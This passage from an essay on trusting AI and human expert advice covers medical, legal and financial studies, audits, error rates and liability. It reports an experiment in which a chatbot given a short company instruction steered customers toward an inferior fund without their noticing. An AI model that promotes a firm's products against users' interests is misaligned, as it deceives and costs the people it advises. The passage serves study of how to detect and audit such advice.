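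Participants earned only £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50, and people might take more care over a pension. The experiment also does not show that any public chatbot promotes funds in this way. But a company that wanted its chatbot to do so would need only a short instruction, and its customers would probably not notice.

### What people go by instead of quality

People who cannot judge advice still have to decide whether to follow it. In medicine, they seem to trust answers that are well written. Shekar and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online service and others from an LLM, and physicians had sorted the LLM's answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and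 many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

In experiments on legal advice by Schneiders and colleagues (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's. A separate group, asked to identify the LLM's texts, did better than chance, so the preference does not seem to depend on people being unable to tell the two apart. Neither this finding nor the medical one is evidence that the AI advice was better, because the people rating it could not judge its quality.

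*Credible, Not Always Correct* examined what people do with such advice by analysing 153 Reddit posts from users who had consulted an LLM about their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the posts, the writer described checking the advice independently, for example with another model, an official source or a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess it before deciding what to do. Most posts mentioned neither. Some of those writers may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their cases are not typical of everyone who asks a chatbot.

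These users could not tell whether the advice stated the law correctly, so they found it credible if it was specific, sounded like a lawyer's, was reassuring or matched another model's answer. Advice with these qualities can be useful even when it gets the law wrong. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. The landlord may not have been able to judge the letter either. Such a letter would be less effective against an opponent with a lawyer, and users reported good outcomes least often in posts about such opponents.

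Asking a forum helps only if somebody there knows the law. The great majority of replies appeared in forums about AI products, where 11% discussed the substance of the problem, compared with about two-thirds in the legal forums. Readers of the AI forums were more often supportive than sceptical, and scepticism was far more common in the legal forums. Someone who posts in an AI forum may therefore get plenty of encouragement from people who do very little to check the advice.

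People also judge advice by whether a human was involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* reports a field experiment in which 130 customers of a German savings bank decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans. The AI was a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, not a chatbot. Some customers received its recommendations directly. Others received recommendations from bankers who saw the AI's risk assessment and then decided what to recommend.

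The bankers changed some of the AI's recommendations but did not make them more accurate. With or without the bankers' changes, the advice was right for seven of the ten loans in the experiment. Customers still followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans. They followed it about as often when the researchers did not mention the AI, so they seem to have been responding to the banker rather than to a belief that the banker and the AI worked better together. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the reason.

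In that setting, trusting the banker made customers better off, because the advice was right more often than not. The same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad. A firm that puts a human name on AI advice may therefore make customers more willing to follow the advice without giving them a better reason to follow it.

However, people do not always prefer human advice. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a professional's. Preferences seem to vary with the setting, which is another reason not to treat them as a measure of quality.

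### Second opinions, audits and error rates

A client who cannot judge one adviser can ask another, but this helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot misses 10% of serious problems and a second adviser also misses 10%, independently. If the client takes the more cautious of the two answers, only 1% of serious problems go unnoticed. If the second adviser repeats 60% of the first one's misses, 6% go unnoticed. Two chatbots with similar training may well share errors, so making them argue, as one Reddit user did, may catch fewer mistakes than the client expects. Taking the more cautious answer also leads to more false alarms. If each adviser independently raises a false alarm in 10% of minor cases, the client will act on one in 19%.

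Free chatbots could be most useful for checking advice from someone who profits from it. A chatbot earns no surgeon's fee or fund commission, so it may flag unnecessary treatment that the seller has a reason to recommend. Graciela Dela Torre's dispute with her lawyer shows the risk, since ChatGPT allegedly supported her against correct advice. A second opinion is safer if the client presents the facts without revealing which answer they hope for, and asks what would change the conclusion.

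Audits do not require the client to judge the advice, because an expert reviews a random sample of it, including cases in which nobody complained. An audit would have been easy for the funds in the Bayreuth experiment, because GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally. An auditor could run the same cases through the bank's version and see that it kept recommending the wrong fund, even if each conversation looked reasonable on its own.

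Greubel and colleagues propose, roughly, that if two available products offer the same benefits and one can never pay more than the other, a firm should not recommend the inferior one without recording a reason specific to the client. They also suggest using unusually low customer satisfaction to trigger a review. In their experiment, satisfaction with the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. That difference could help flag a problem across thousands of customers, but a rating of 3.75 would hardly alarm an individual customer.

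Audits are harder where experts disagree about the right answer, as they often did about the urgency of psychiatric cases. Audits also need large samples to detect rare, serious errors. To be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 random cases without one. An auditor can test an AI model on thousands of cases before it advises anyone, which is impossible with a doctor, but a new version of the model would need testing again.

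Publishing the results would let clients compare advisers without judging the advice themselves. There is some evidence that such outside information helps. In a field experiment on repair services cited by Erlei, online ratings improved outcomes for customers, while the chance to diagnose the fault themselves did not. Repair ratings are probably more informative than ratings of legal or medical advice, though, because a customer can see whether the device works.

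A published error rate can also mislead. ChatGPT Health's rate of missed emergencies was 51.6% or 17%, depending on which cases the researchers counted. A company could reduce that rate by sending nearly everyone to hospital. A useful test would therefore report missed emergencies and false alarms separately, use cases chosen by someone other than the company, and have real users make the final decision. Comparing the AI with professionals would also require the professionals' error rates on the same cases, which professions rarely publish.

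### Liability that clients seldom enforce

Liability was the most effective rule in the experiments, but it was much stronger there than it is in real life. Under the game's liability rule, an expert could not leave a client's problem unsolved, whereas a real expert can and may later have to pay damages.

In the model, under-treating a serious problem saves the expert 4, so a selfish expert will treat it properly only if the expected damages (the chance of having to pay times the amount) are at least 4. If damages are 10, the value of the solution the client did not receive, the chance of having to pay must be at least 40%. The old American studies of malpractice imply that between 1% and 7% of negligently injured patients received compensation. Damages would have to be about 57 at 7%, nearly six times the client's loss, and 400 at 1%.

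Real professionals are less selfish than the expert in this calculation, and they also fear losing their licences. Human experts in Erlei's market were mostly honest even without liability. But when a company's AI follows a profitable instruction, conscience cannot make up for weak liability, and the company has little reason to change the instruction because people rarely claim damages.

Detecting more of the harm may be more practical than multiplying damages, and audits can find harm that clients never noticed. In the compensation scheme for British Steel pension advice, the regulator required advice firms to review their own past cases instead of waiting for each steelworker to discover the mistake. AI companies could make such reviews cheaper by keeping a record of every recommendation. A regulator that found a dangerous error could then require the company to identify the other users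 who received the same advice, warn them, and compensate those it harmed. The records would contain people's medical, legal and financial secrets, however, so reviewers would need strict limits on what they could see and pass on.
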